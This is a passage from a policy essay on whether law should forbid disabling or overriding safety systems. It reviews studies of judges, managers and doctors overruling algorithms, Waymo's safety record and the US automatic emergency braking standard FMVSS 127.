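None of the three American rules sets a fixed time limit on its exceptions. The nuclear and aviation exceptions last as long as the need does, which is sensible but leaves a tired crew to judge when to end them. The railway exceptions depend on how the locomotive is used. Its alerter may be off while another engine tows it, but must be on again when it leads a train. If somebody forgets to turn it back on, the next driver who notices and departs anyway commits an offence.

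A safety system can turn itself back on, as Honda's braking system does at every start, so the owner doesn't have to remember to do it. This works well for owners who forget, and for those who switch the system off in a bad mood and would otherwise leave it off for years. The approach works badly when the system is faulty. An owner with a misaligned sensor has to switch the braking off every morning, and after a few weeks does so without thinking, even after the garage has repaired the sensor.

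Timing is the other difficulty. A safety system that returns after a fixed ten minutes may do so during the manoeuvre the operator switched it off for. In a car, the system can wait until the car stops, but an aircraft or a power station may not stop for hours. A better design would warn the operator shortly before the system returns and allow one extension per warning, which the machine records. An operator who needs five extensions in a row has a broken safety system, and should have to repair it or stop the machine.

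### Records and reviews

A ban with exceptions depends on someone finding out afterwards what happened. The railway rule addresses this by counting the train's operation recorder as a safety device. An engineer who wilfully disables the recorder breaks the rule even without touching the alerter. An equivalent rule for AI would treat a model's logs as part of its safeguards, so that a company could not lawfully switch off the logging and then claim never to have touched the filters.

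Even a complete record of overrides can be useless. A log may show that a driver cancelled an automatic stop at 14:03 but not that a truck was close behind. The log may also belong to the manufacturer, which has an interest in blaming the driver rather than its own software. And a company that stores a million overrides a year may never review any of them, so a law that requires logging should also specify who reads the logs and how many cases that person has to examine.

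A reviewer also knows how the decision turned out. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a warning of American missiles was false and, against his orders, did not respond with force. He was right, and Crootof and colleagues suggest that his distrust of the system may have averted a world war. A reviewer who considered only whether he followed orders would have condemned him, but one who considered only results would praise any reckless decision that happened to turn out well. The nuclear standard is better than either test because it requires the reviewer to judge whether the decision was reasonable given what the crew could know.

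Reviews can also frighten people out of using an exception that the law gives them. Many American states require doctors to consult a database before they prescribe opioids, and the company Appriss supplies an algorithm that scores each patient's risk. Appriss insists that the score doesn't replace the doctor's judgement, and researchers worry that the tool mistakes cancer patients for people who go from doctor to doctor collecting drugs. But a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing, so it is safer for the doctor to follow the score.

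Patients who go without painkillers because an operator obeyed the system do not appear in any record of overrides. A reviewer who looks only at overrides will therefore find some reckless ones but no cases of excessive obedience. The reviewer should also look at a sample of cases in which the operator obeyed the system and someone was harmed.

### When the exception becomes the routine

The opposite danger is that people use an exception so often that the ban stops having any effect. The captain of the American destroyer USS John S. McCain soon stopped trusting the ship's navigation system because of repeated glitches. He often ran it in a backup manual mode, which existed for good reasons but also disabled built-in safeguards. In 2017 the ship collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. According to Crootof and colleagues, the missing safeguards made the disaster possible.

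Each time the captain used the manual mode, his decision was understandable because the equipment kept failing. A stricter ban would have forced him to rely on the faulty system. The ship lacked somebody ashore to notice how often it was in manual mode and either repair the system or take it out of service.

A legislator could keep the exception rare by counting how often people use it. Suppose the designers of a truck's automatic braking system expect each driver to cancel about one stop a year, but a fleet of 1,000 trucks reports 40,000 cancelled stops in a year. Either the drivers are cancelling stops they shouldn't, or the brakes are reacting to hazards that aren't there. The count doesn't show which, but it does show that cancelling is no longer an exception. The law could require an independent inspection within a month of a fleet passing a set limit, with the company paying if its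 drivers are at fault and the manufacturer paying if its software is. However, a company close to the limit may press its drivers not to cancel stops that they should cancel.

Exceptions can also multiply. The nuclear rule has an exception for protecting the public, and it now has a second that lets a plant depart from its licence in a national security emergency when government objectives immediately require it. An act of Congress or a presidential order under existing law can establish such an emergency. There may be good reasons for this, such as a war in which the country needs the electricity. But unlike the first exception, the second lets the government accept more risk from the reactor. Any legislature that bans disabling AI safety systems should expect armies, police forces and intelligence services to request similar exceptions, usually arguing that the details are secret.

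## Do people do better than the system when they overrule it?

Supporters of a ban and those who would leave the last word to a person make different assumptions about how often overrides are justified. Researchers have tested this mainly on judges, managers and doctors. The systems in their studies only give advice, and some are simple points scores rather than AI, so the results are at best a rough guide to automatic brakes.

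### Judges who depart from a risk score

Bail judges in a large city in the eastern United States decide whether defendants go home or to jail before trial. They receive a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk that the defendant will miss a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. Each score is based on points for things like age and earlier convictions. If the score for a new arrest reaches 6, the report recommends jail.

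*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overruled the algorithm's recommendation in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm would have released, and released 54% of those it would have detained.

Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because lenient judges release more risky people and a simple count of who misbehaved would mostly measure leniency. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the algorithm had picked the 80%. On average, the judges' choices raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with the algorithm's. About 10% of the judges beat the algorithm,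 but the other 90% did worse than it, and 69% of all the judges did worse than if they had drawn names at random.

### The outcome nobody sees

A defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so nobody finds out whether the judge was right to keep them there. Most studies of overrides have some version of this problem. When a driver cancels an automatic stop and nothing happens, the stop was probably unnecessary, but if the driver lets the car brake, nobody learns whether there would have been a crash.

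Missing data on how detained defendants would have behaved if released can make it impossible to tell whether judges do better than an algorithm. Angelova and colleagues had a way around this problem, but they also calculated what they could have concluded without it, assuming first that every detained defendant would have behaved well and then that every one would have behaved badly. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

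Angelova and colleagues compared judges to estimate how all defendants would behave if released. Which judge hears a case depends largely on who is on duty, so over time all the judges see similar defendants. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given score, and the behaviour of those defendants shows what the whole group would do. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the rate of misconduct and extended the line to the point where a judge would release everybody. This gave a misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants, compared with 15.9% among those the judges actually released, so the judges had released a slightly riskier group than the average defendant.

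The results depend on that extended line. They are also imprecise. The standard error on the 69% is 14 points, so the true share of judges who did worse than chance could be under half. The method also assumes that the judges were trying only to prevent misconduct, as the law required. The results changed little when the researchers looked at serious offences alone or at defendants of different races separately, which makes it less likely that the judges had another aim.

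Another study of bail had the opposite result. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see a similar risk score. According to *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), seeing the score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and replacing the judge with the score would have made them worse. When the two disagreed, the score tended to be harsher. So a legislator can't tell from one city's results whether judges elsewhere should be free to depart from their scores.

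### Managers who hire against the test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 companies that recruit for simple service jobs comparable to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated every applicant green, yellow or red. Managers could see the rating and were free to ignore it. After the companies introduced the test, 445 managers hired about 91,000 people from 400,000 applicants.

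In this study, managers made an exception when they hired a yellow applicant and left a green one unhired, or hired a red applicant and left a yellow or green one unhired. They made about 22% of the possible exceptions. Hoffman and colleagues judged the results by how long the new workers stayed, because the companies paid for weeks of training and half the workers left within 99 days.

Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Workers hired by a manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation above the average stayed for 6% to 7% less time. To check whether those managers simply had poor green applicants to choose from, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Green applicants who had lost out to a red one stayed 14% longer than the red one did, and yellow applicants stayed 12% longer. The managers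 don't seem to have traded length of stay for speed, since exceptions were not associated with higher output per hour where the companies measured it.

The main weakness is that the data contain hires but no job offers. If all the green applicants turn a job down and the manager hires a yellow one, the manager appears to have overruled the test. The result held when Hoffman and colleagues kept only the cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this error is less likely. The study also compares managers who overrule the test often with managers who do so rarely, so it is good evidence against frequent exceptions but much weaker evidence on whether companies should forbid them altogether. Hoffman and colleagues mention capping the number of exceptions as another option.

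### When the AI is the better of the two

Supporters of a ban want it only where the system is more reliable than the operator. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), an analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, found that involving a person hurt performance most in such cases. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, the person received the AI's advice and then made the final decision.

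Vaccaro and colleagues compared tasks as different as reading X-rays and spotting fake reviews by expressing the differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. People with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did 0.46 better than people alone on tasks where people were better than the AI, and 0.54 worse than the AI alone on tasks where the AI was better.

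One set of experiments in the analysis shows both patterns. When classifying photographs of birds, people got 81% right and the AI got 73%, but together they reached 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right and the AI got 73%, but together they got 69%, less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, the people who are worst at a task would also be the least able to follow a rule that lets them override the system only when they know better.

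These are averages over very different experiments, many with paid volunteers and no training, and all with AI older than today's. The volunteers also had little chance to improve. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis and found that the typical participant made 30 decisions in one session, without practice and without ever learning which were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions in which people were told the correct answers. With that feedback, the combination did slightly better than the better of the two alone (0.12), but without it the combination did worse (−0.17). The gap was widest when the AI also explained its advice (0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without).

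None of these experiments deliberately varied the feedback, so something else about the studies may explain the difference. The estimates are also uncertain. Still, it would be odd to forbid pilots with 10,000 hours of experience to override a system because untrained volunteers did badly after half an hour. But experienced people often get no feedback either. A driver who cancels an automatic stop, for example, rarely finds out what it would have prevented.

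### Doctors in 2025 and 2026

Medicine has produced the most recent evidence, with AI closer to today's.

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) showed 13 ear specialists and trainees 100 photographs of diseased ears, first without AI and then, three months later, with the AI's diagnosis on the screen. In 499 of the 1,300 readings, a doctor's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. The doctors switched to the AI's answer 395 times and rejected it 104 times. They were right in 31.7% of those rejections. The AI alone got 95% of the main diagnoses right, and none of the three groups of doctors reached that figure even with its help, although the trainees improved greatly. By the break-even calculation in the case for a ban, forbidding those rejections would have done more good than harm, unless blocking a correct rejection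 did more than about twice as much harm as allowing a wrong one.

But the researchers had kept only photographs on which two specialists agreed, which removed the ambiguous cases where a third opinion might help most. The doctors also saw only a still picture, while in a clinic they could have asked the patient what hurt.

A trial published in June 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested a language model on real consultations. The model read the clinicians' notes and raised a red alert for anything it classed as wrong or harmful. A panel of experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated 92% of the model's outputs as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, and partly or not at all in the other 805. The panel considered the clinician's decision justified in 284 of the 1,000 cases, so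 it considered at most 35% of the 805 departures justified. The trial found no difference between clinics with and without the model on measures including how often patients got the right antibiotics.

Breast screening shows why the share of overrides that prove justified doesn't settle whether people do better than the system. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers about 460,000 women at 12 German screening sites. Where doctors used the AI, it marked some 155,000 scans as normal. The doctors still sent 8,032 of these to a conference of colleagues for review, called 1,905 of the women back for tests, and found 20 cancers.

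Doctors were right in only about one in 400 of the scans where they doubted the AI. Each cancer they found this way also meant 94 needless recalls, but many people would accept that many second looks and recalls to catch a tumour. Others would use the doctors' time elsewhere, because the AI's alerts did more good. The software flagged 2,233 scans that a doctor had just called normal. Doctors accepted 1,077 of these alerts and found 204 cancers as a result. They rejected the other 1,156, usually without further tests, so any cancers in those scans could go undetected.

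Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans the AI marked as normal. Compared with the group without AI, the AI group would still have found 16.7% more cancers, rather than the 17.6% more found when doctors read every scan, and would have recalled 15% fewer women. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, which may have affected the comparison. Vara, one of the institutions behind the study, makes the software.

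When researchers know in advance which scans show cancer, they can count how often doctors wrongly dismiss the AI's warnings. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, doctors acted as second readers after the AI. They missed 45 cancers in 1,760 readings. The AI had flagged 13 of these, and the doctors had dismissed those warnings. The AI had missed the other 32, so overruling it less often would not have caught them.

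Doctors have tended not to get the full benefit of language models. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76%, and those who couldn't scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points more than the doctors without it. Doctors may have learned to use such models better since. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial in which doctors with AI clearly outperformed doctors without it, but still weren't clearly better than the AI alone.

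### What the successful minority knew

According to Angelova and colleagues, the 10% of judges who beat the algorithm made better use of information that the score leaves out. They overruled it at least as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. In a survey, they attached more importance than the less successful judges to mental health, drug problems and money, and less to demographic characteristics such as race. The less successful judges also reacted more to dramatic events. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk people, without improving the results.

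A person's information helps only if the system doesn't already have it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses this mathematically. Suppose a doctor and an AI look at the same scan and both find it suspicious. A doctor who treats the AI as an independent second opinion becomes far more confident than the evidence warrants, because both drew their conclusion from the same picture. The more their information overlaps, the more harm this mistake does. When the overlap is large enough, the model implies that one of the two should decide alone. If the doctor has also examined the patient, the two together can do better than either alone.

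The law could therefore let people override the system for reasons it can't take into account, such as a patient's allergy that isn't in the record, but not because they weigh the same facts differently. The operator would have to state the reason, and a reviewer could check whether the system had no way to account for it. Like requiring a second person's consent, this would suit only decisions that leave time for it.

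A regulator that wanted to license only people who are good at overriding would have trouble identifying them. Years of experience, a law degree and political affiliation did not predict which judges did well. Only a career in the police did, and judges with that background were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. Past performance was more useful, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second. But even with hundreds of cases per judge, Angelova and colleagues considered most individual estimates too imprecise to rely on, and an engineer who overrides a reactor's safety system twice in a career would provide far less evidence.

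Skilled people may also depart from good rules for good reasons. Angelova and colleagues cite research by Finkelstein and others, who found that doctors and their close relatives follow official medication guidelines less often than other patients. The doctors may know when a guideline doesn't fit, or they may just be overconfident about their own families.

### The ironies of automation

People can also make the opposite mistake and obey a system that is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82%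 of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

Explanations from the AI don't seem to protect people much from its errors. *From model failure to system harm* summarises a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a deliberately biased AI cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians which part of the image the AI had used made no significant difference.

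In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, about chemical plants, power stations and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this was to be expected. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, she observed, but they leave people the parts they couldn't work out how to automate, which are often the hardest. The operator's other job is to keep watch, and when nothing happens on the screen, people can pay close attention for little more than half an hour.

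Operators also lose skill when a machine does the work for them. Yet they take over only when something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than someone who runs the plant by hand every day. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the largest investment in operator training.

There is now some evidence that people lose skill when they work with AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one suspicious growth in 28% of patients before it was introduced and in 22% a few months afterwards. The study was not randomised, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. If the effect is real, the same doctors would now be worse at noticing what the AI misses.

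A more accurate AI can make this problem worse. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua gave professional recruiters AI advisers of different quality. Those with the weaker AI learned to work with it better and improved, with most of the effect coming from the more experienced recruiters. Dell'Acqua concludes that getting the best results from people and AI together may require a less accurate AI, which keeps people alert. Deliberately weakening a safety system would be hard to justify, but a hospital could occasionally include a scan with a known answer that the AI gets wrong and check whether the doctors notice.

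### When oversight only reassures

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that such findings undermine most laws that require a human in the loop. People mostly can't do what these laws expect of them, and the requirement can do harm by making a faulty algorithm look acceptable. An agency can point to the official who signs off every decision, and that official may then become another of Elish's moral crumple zones.

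Two American courts reasoned much as Green describes. The supreme courts of Indiana, in *Malenchik* (2010), and Wisconsin, in *Loomis* (2016), allowed judges to use risk scores in sentencing and relied on their discretion to give the scores proper weight. The Wisconsin court knew that the score it was considering was imperfect. Neither court based its decision on measurements of how well judges correct for a score's flaws. Years later, most judges in the mid-Atlantic city made decisions worse by overruling the system.

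Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency that wants to use an algorithm. The agency should first show that the algorithm suits the decision, and then show by experiment that the people meant to oversee it can do so. The public should be able to review and reject the plan. If the oversight doesn't work, the agency may have to give up the algorithm.

If the overseer of a bad system is shown to be useless, that is a reason to improve the system, train the overseer or return to deciding by hand. It does not justify a ban on overriding, which would leave the bad system's decisions in force.

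Automation bias is a particularly poor argument for a ban, because people with this bias override the system too rarely. In Dratsch's experiment, even the inexperienced radiologists rated a fifth of the scans correctly when the AI was wrong. If they had been required to follow it, they would have rated none of those scans correctly. The AI's suggestions in the main part of the experiment were right only 70% of the time, less often than the radiologists were when it wasn't misleading them. No sensible legislator would have made this system binding.

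The studies of judges, managers and ear doctors are better evidence for a ban, because they measured the overrides themselves. They support limits on overriding when decisions are frequent and similar, the system has most of the relevant facts, and a single mistake in either direction is not a catastrophe, none of which is true of a reactor emergency.

### How a regulator could establish reliability

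All this assumes that somebody has already shown the system to be more reliable than people. That is fairly easy for common errors. A hospital, for example, can check an AI on a few thousand scans with known answers. For rare disasters, a simple statistical rule called the rule of three shows how much testing is needed.

Suppose each trial has a probability p of ending in disaster, independently of the others. The chance of n trials in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean trials, p could still be fairly high if the testers were lucky. The usual convention is to rule out values of p that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest value that remains satisfies

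(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

A system that has completed 100 trials without a disaster may therefore still have a failure rate of up to 3%. After 3,000 such trials, the limit is 0.1%.

In 2024, about 39,000 people died on US roads, or roughly 1.2 for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its driverless cars kill fewer people per mile than that, a company would need 250 million miles without a death (3 divided by the death rate per mile). *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) used a slightly lower death rate and got 275 million. It also found that estimating a driverless car's true death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, if that rate was close to the human one.

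| Miles without a death | Deaths to expect at the US average of 2024 | Highest death rate still plausible, per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 56.7 million | 0.7 | 5.3 |
| 127 million | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 250 million | 3 | 1.2 |
| 1 billion | 12 | 0.3 |

The first two rows match published totals from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities: 56.7 million miles by January 2025 and 127 million by September 2025. It has driven much further since. Its actual record includes deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and somebody died. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of a Waymo and was then struck by another car. Neither death looks like the software's fault. Even without these deaths, Waymo's death rate could still have been twice the human average. Counting them raises the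 highest plausible rate to about 5 per 100 million miles. That comparison is harsh on Waymo, because the national figure counts a death once even if several vehicles were involved.

So 127 million miles were too few to tell from deaths alone whether Waymo's cars were safer. Injuries are much more common, so a difference can be detected sooner. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared the first 56.7 million miles with human driving in the same cities and found about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Waymo later reported a reduction of about 90%, using data up to September 2025. Chance is very unlikely to explain a difference this large. The difference makes fewer deaths likely too, but injury statistics would not reveal a rare kind of failure that kills many people at once until it happened.

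The rule of three also assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same. Waymo updates its software regularly, and strictly speaking the count of miles should restart with each update. A regulator who insisted on this would never approve anything, but ignoring it could mean approving a car on the record of software it no longer runs. Miles driven in cities with little snow, however many, are also weak evidence of how the cars would perform in a Minnesota winter.

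Waymo's record is the best evidence so far that a car can do well when its passengers can't override it. Passengers can still ask the car to pull over, which is a form of shutdown, and remote staff can respond when the software sends a query about an uncertain situation. But because the comparison is with ordinary human drivers, it doesn't show whether an attentive person with a brake pedal would have prevented some of the remaining crashes or caused new ones.

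To find out whether people do better than the system when they overrule it, a regulator would have to compare how the same system performs when people can and can't override it. It could start with recordings of drivers cancelling an automatic stop, and have engineers reconstruct what the stop would have done. A trucking company could go further and, for a year, prevent drivers from overriding the automatic brakes in half its trucks, chosen at random. Some drivers assigned to those trucks would object, with good reason. But a law that required this in every truck at once would subject all drivers to the same experiment, without a comparison group.

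Even if drivers in the locked trucks tried to cancel 3,000 stops and nobody was seriously hurt, the regulator could be 95% confident only that fewer than 1 in 1,000 blocked overrides leads to a serious injury. In a country where drivers try to cancel ten million stops a year, that would still allow for nearly 10,000 serious injuries a year.

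## The US rule on automatic emergency braking

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which NHTSA issued in May 2024, requires automatic emergency braking in nearly all new cars and light trucks and forbids carmakers to supply a control that turns it off. The standard applies whether or not the braking uses AI. In 2021, Congress had ordered a standard for automatic braking but let the agency decide whether to allow an off switch. Nobody ran an experiment on removing the switch before NHTSA issued the rule.

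### When the brakes come on

A camera, a radar or both measure how far away an obstacle is and how fast the car is approaching it. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the time left before a collision. When that time gets short, the car sounds an alarm and shows a red symbol. The system then applies the brakes if the driver hasn't, or adds force if the driver is braking too gently, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), which explains the standard.

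The standard, as eCFR reproduces it, requires the system to work at 10 to 145 km/h for a vehicle ahead and at 10 to 73 km/h for a pedestrian. On a test track, the car must avoid touching a dummy vehicle at up to 80 km/h without help from the driver, and at up to 100 km/h if the driver also brakes. It must avoid a dummy pedestrian in both daylight and darkness. These tests are much harder than those carmakers were used to. In 2016, 20 manufacturers promised to make automatic braking standard equipment, but the fastest test in that agreement was at 40 km/h.

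A rough calculation shows that at 80 km/h automatic brakes have to come on while an attentive driver could still steer past the obstacle, whereas at 40 km/h they need not come on until it is too late to swerve. A car that brakes at 0.9 g, close to the limit on dry tarmac, needs 7 metres to stop from 40 km/h and 28 metres from 80 km/h. Without braking, it would cover those distances in 0.63 and 1.26 seconds, so braking has to start at least that long before the collision. A driver who swerves at 0.5 g needs about 0.9 seconds to move two metres sideways, whatever the speed.

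Honda, Nissan and others objected that a car that must never touch the obstacle has to brake earlier, on weaker evidence, and will therefore brake unnecessarily more often. Honda's example was a road that curves to the left with a car parked on the right, straight ahead of the sensors but not in the driver's path. NHTSA answered that a good system can detect the shape of the road, and that swerving at high speed works only if the next lane has free space and the driver can handle the manoeuvre. This answer is fair for emergencies, but less convincing for the everyday case of a driver who closes in on a slow van before changing lanes.

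### What the standard forbids

Section S5.4.2 forbids any control that puts the braking into a mode in which it would fail the track tests. This bans an off switch and also a "sport" setting that brakes too late to pass, but allows a setting that still passes. The track tests therefore define, at least for cars, how much weakening counts as disabling. No such test exists for the severity thresholds on Microsoft's filters.

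The standard makes four exceptions:

- Police vehicles may have a secure off switch, because officers sometimes ram a suspect's car or drive in tight formation.
- The braking may go off when the driver selects low-range four-wheel drive, a setting for slow off-road driving.
- It may go off in "tow mode", because hard braking can make a car and trailer jack-knife if the trailer has no brakes of its own.
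- It may go off when the driver activates another system that interferes with it.

The braking must return to normal each time the driver starts the car, except after a trip in low-range four-wheel drive. The car must also monitor the system and show a warning light if it detects a fault or a blocked sensor. NHTSA (2024) confirmed, in answer to Toyota, that the system may then reduce its braking or switch itself off. This can stop false braking once the car detects a misaligned sensor, but a driver who notices the problem first has no switch to turn the system off.

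These exceptions give carmakers considerable freedom. The rule doesn't require a trailer to be attached in tow mode, although NHTSA expects carmakers to design systems that check for one. Carmakers may also fit an off switch for electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to prevent a skid, and may design that switch to turn off automatic braking too. The carmakers' trade association warned that drivers who only wanted to turn off the automatic braking would then lose both. NHTSA replied that this was the carmaker's choice and that the braking would come back on the next time the car was started. NHTSA is correct, but it accepts that some owners will still have an off switch and that using it will make them less safe than a switch for the braking alone would.

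### The dispute over the switch

NHTSA estimates that the standard will save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year. Roughly speaking, the agency took the crashes that automatic braking could affect, used track tests to estimate how many cars would still hit something and how hard, and adjusted for the more varied conditions on real roads. In 2019, rear-end crashes involving cars and light trucks killed 1,798 people, and motor vehicles of all kinds killed 6,272 pedestrians. The estimate looks small beside those figures, probably because about 90% of the light vehicles built in 2022 already had some automatic braking, and the estimate counts only the benefit of improving it.

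The figure of 362 lives saved is for the whole standard. When NHTSA refused to allow an off switch, it said a switch would "significantly" compromise the life-saving benefits, but it didn't estimate how many of those lives would be lost.

Cities such as Philadelphia and Houston, an ambulance service and several safety groups supported the ban on an off switch. Most of the industry opposed it. Volkswagen, Honda and the car dealers' association expected customers to be annoyed. The dealers cited a *Consumer Reports* survey in which only 59% of respondents were satisfied with their automatic braking. AAA, the motorists' organisation, thought drivers would accept the technology more readily if they or the car could turn it off. A group of parts suppliers called the braking an "assist function" and argued that whoever is responsible for driving should be able to turn it off.

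NHTSA rejected all of this. It disputed the label and said that even an assistance function wouldn't need an off switch. Automatic braking had been on sale for years, so the agency saw no reason to expect customers to revolt. It accepted that false braking causes complaints but regarded this as an engineering problem for carmakers to solve.

That last reply contains a good argument about incentives. A carmaker whose automatic brakes react to shadows can tell customers to switch them off. If there is no switch, it has to improve the software or deal with angry owners. NHTSA also says it will monitor complaints and hold manufacturers responsible for defects. But without a switch, the carmaker can no longer learn from how often customers disable automatic braking. Which effect is larger depends on how quickly NHTSA acts on complaints.

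Other commenters described situations in which automatic braking is dangerous or useless. A snowplough can block the sensors. Some drivers know of a structure on their daily route that always triggers the brakes. They also mentioned car washes, tyre chains and racetracks. NHTSA agreed that the braking should sometimes be off, but wanted the car to switch it off automatically. One manufacturer had already designed a vehicle that detects a plough blade, disables the braking, and restores it when the owner removes the blade.

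Hyundai's American technical centre pointed out that a manual switch also covers situations nobody has thought of yet. Automatic deactivation can't, because an engineer has to foresee a situation before programming the car to recognise it. The US nuclear regulator gave up its absolute ban after Three Mile Island because it, too, was concerned about unforeseen situations. But the argument is weaker for cars than for reactors, because a driver who meets an unforeseen problem can usually stop the car, and a crew can't stop a reactor so easily.

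After NHTSA issued the final rule, the carmakers' association and Volkswagen petitioned again, with a longer list of situations in which drivers might need to switch the system off: parades, supporting cyclists in races, and carrying a roof-mounted canoe that overhangs the windscreen. NHTSA replied that a well-designed system would detect the canoe and deactivate itself, and that the standard doesn't apply to racing cars built only for the track. It gave no separate answer about parades, though a car at walking pace is below the 10 km/h at which the standard starts to require braking.

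### Steering and accelerating

Standard 127 has no provision on whether a driver may override an individual automatic stop. In the track tests, the test driver has to release the accelerator within half a second of the warning and hardly touches the steering wheel. A car would therefore pass even if its automatic braking stopped whenever the driver pressed the accelerator to the floor. NHTSA also wrote that the rule doesn't specify what the system must do when a driver steers to avoid a crash.

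The carmaker decides whether the driver can cancel an automatic stop. Many let the driver do so by accelerating hard, so a driver with a truck close behind can usually keep the car from stopping. But the standard doesn't give drivers this right, and a carmaker could comply with it while selling a car whose automatic stops nobody can cancel.

Such a right would have a drawback, because frightened drivers sometimes press the accelerator when they mean to brake. If the car treats every hard press as a decision to override, it releases the brakes when the driver needs them. Designers can reduce the problem by requiring a longer press or by checking whether the driver is also steering, but either method also delays a driver who has a good reason to override.

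For most drivers, the result is close to a ban on disabling the system, though they can still override it. NHTSA wrote the restriction on disabling into law, but not the permission to override.

### Who has to obey

The ban on an off switch applies to carmakers. A second law, section 30122 of title 49 of the US Code, also covers businesses that handle the car afterwards. It forbids carmakers, distributors, dealers, rental companies and repair businesses to knowingly "make inoperative" any device installed to comply with a federal safety standard. As NHTSA interprets this law, a business can break it without actually knowing that its work would disable the device. A repair shop doesn't have to restore automatic braking that a crash has destroyed, but it must return the car with safety systems that work at least as well as when the car came in.

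Owners are not on section 30122's list, and NHTSA relies on this gap. It refused to let carmakers put an off switch in ambulances and fire engines, partly because the services that own them can modify them. In the rare cases where a snowplough would disable automatic emergency braking, it expects the business fitting the plough to leave the final step to the customer. It wrote an exemption from section 30122 for police cars, which outside workshops often modify.

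Companies can be owners too, so even if the standard had been in force, this law would probably not have stopped Uber from disabling the factory-fitted automatic braking on the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

The rule can have perverse results. If a car built in 2032 brakes for no reason every week and the manufacturer has no remedy yet, a trained mechanic may not disconnect the automatic braking, but the owner may try it with the help of a video, at the risk of damaging the ordinary brakes. A law meant to keep the system on would bind the owner too. If some exceptions are acceptable, the law would let mechanics do the work under stated conditions and record it.

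Section 30122 covers only equipment that a safety standard requires, and no standard in force requires automatic braking yet. A garage could therefore disconnect it for the owner of the 2025 Honda Pilot without breaking this law, as long as the work left all required equipment intact.

Regulators have proposed to go further for heavy trucks. Under a mandate from Congress, NHTSA (2023) proposed requiring automatic braking in heavy vehicles. Proposed changes to the rules for trucking companies would also require the system to be on while the vehicle is in operation. A haulage company could then not legally switch it off to make its trucks arrive sooner, whereas Standard 127 places no such restriction on people who operate cars. The plan is still unfinished. According to Safety+Health's *New requirements for automatic braking and electronic logging*, the Department of Transportation's July 2026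 agenda lists a supplemental proposal, which agencies issue when they have substantially changed the original.

### The European switch

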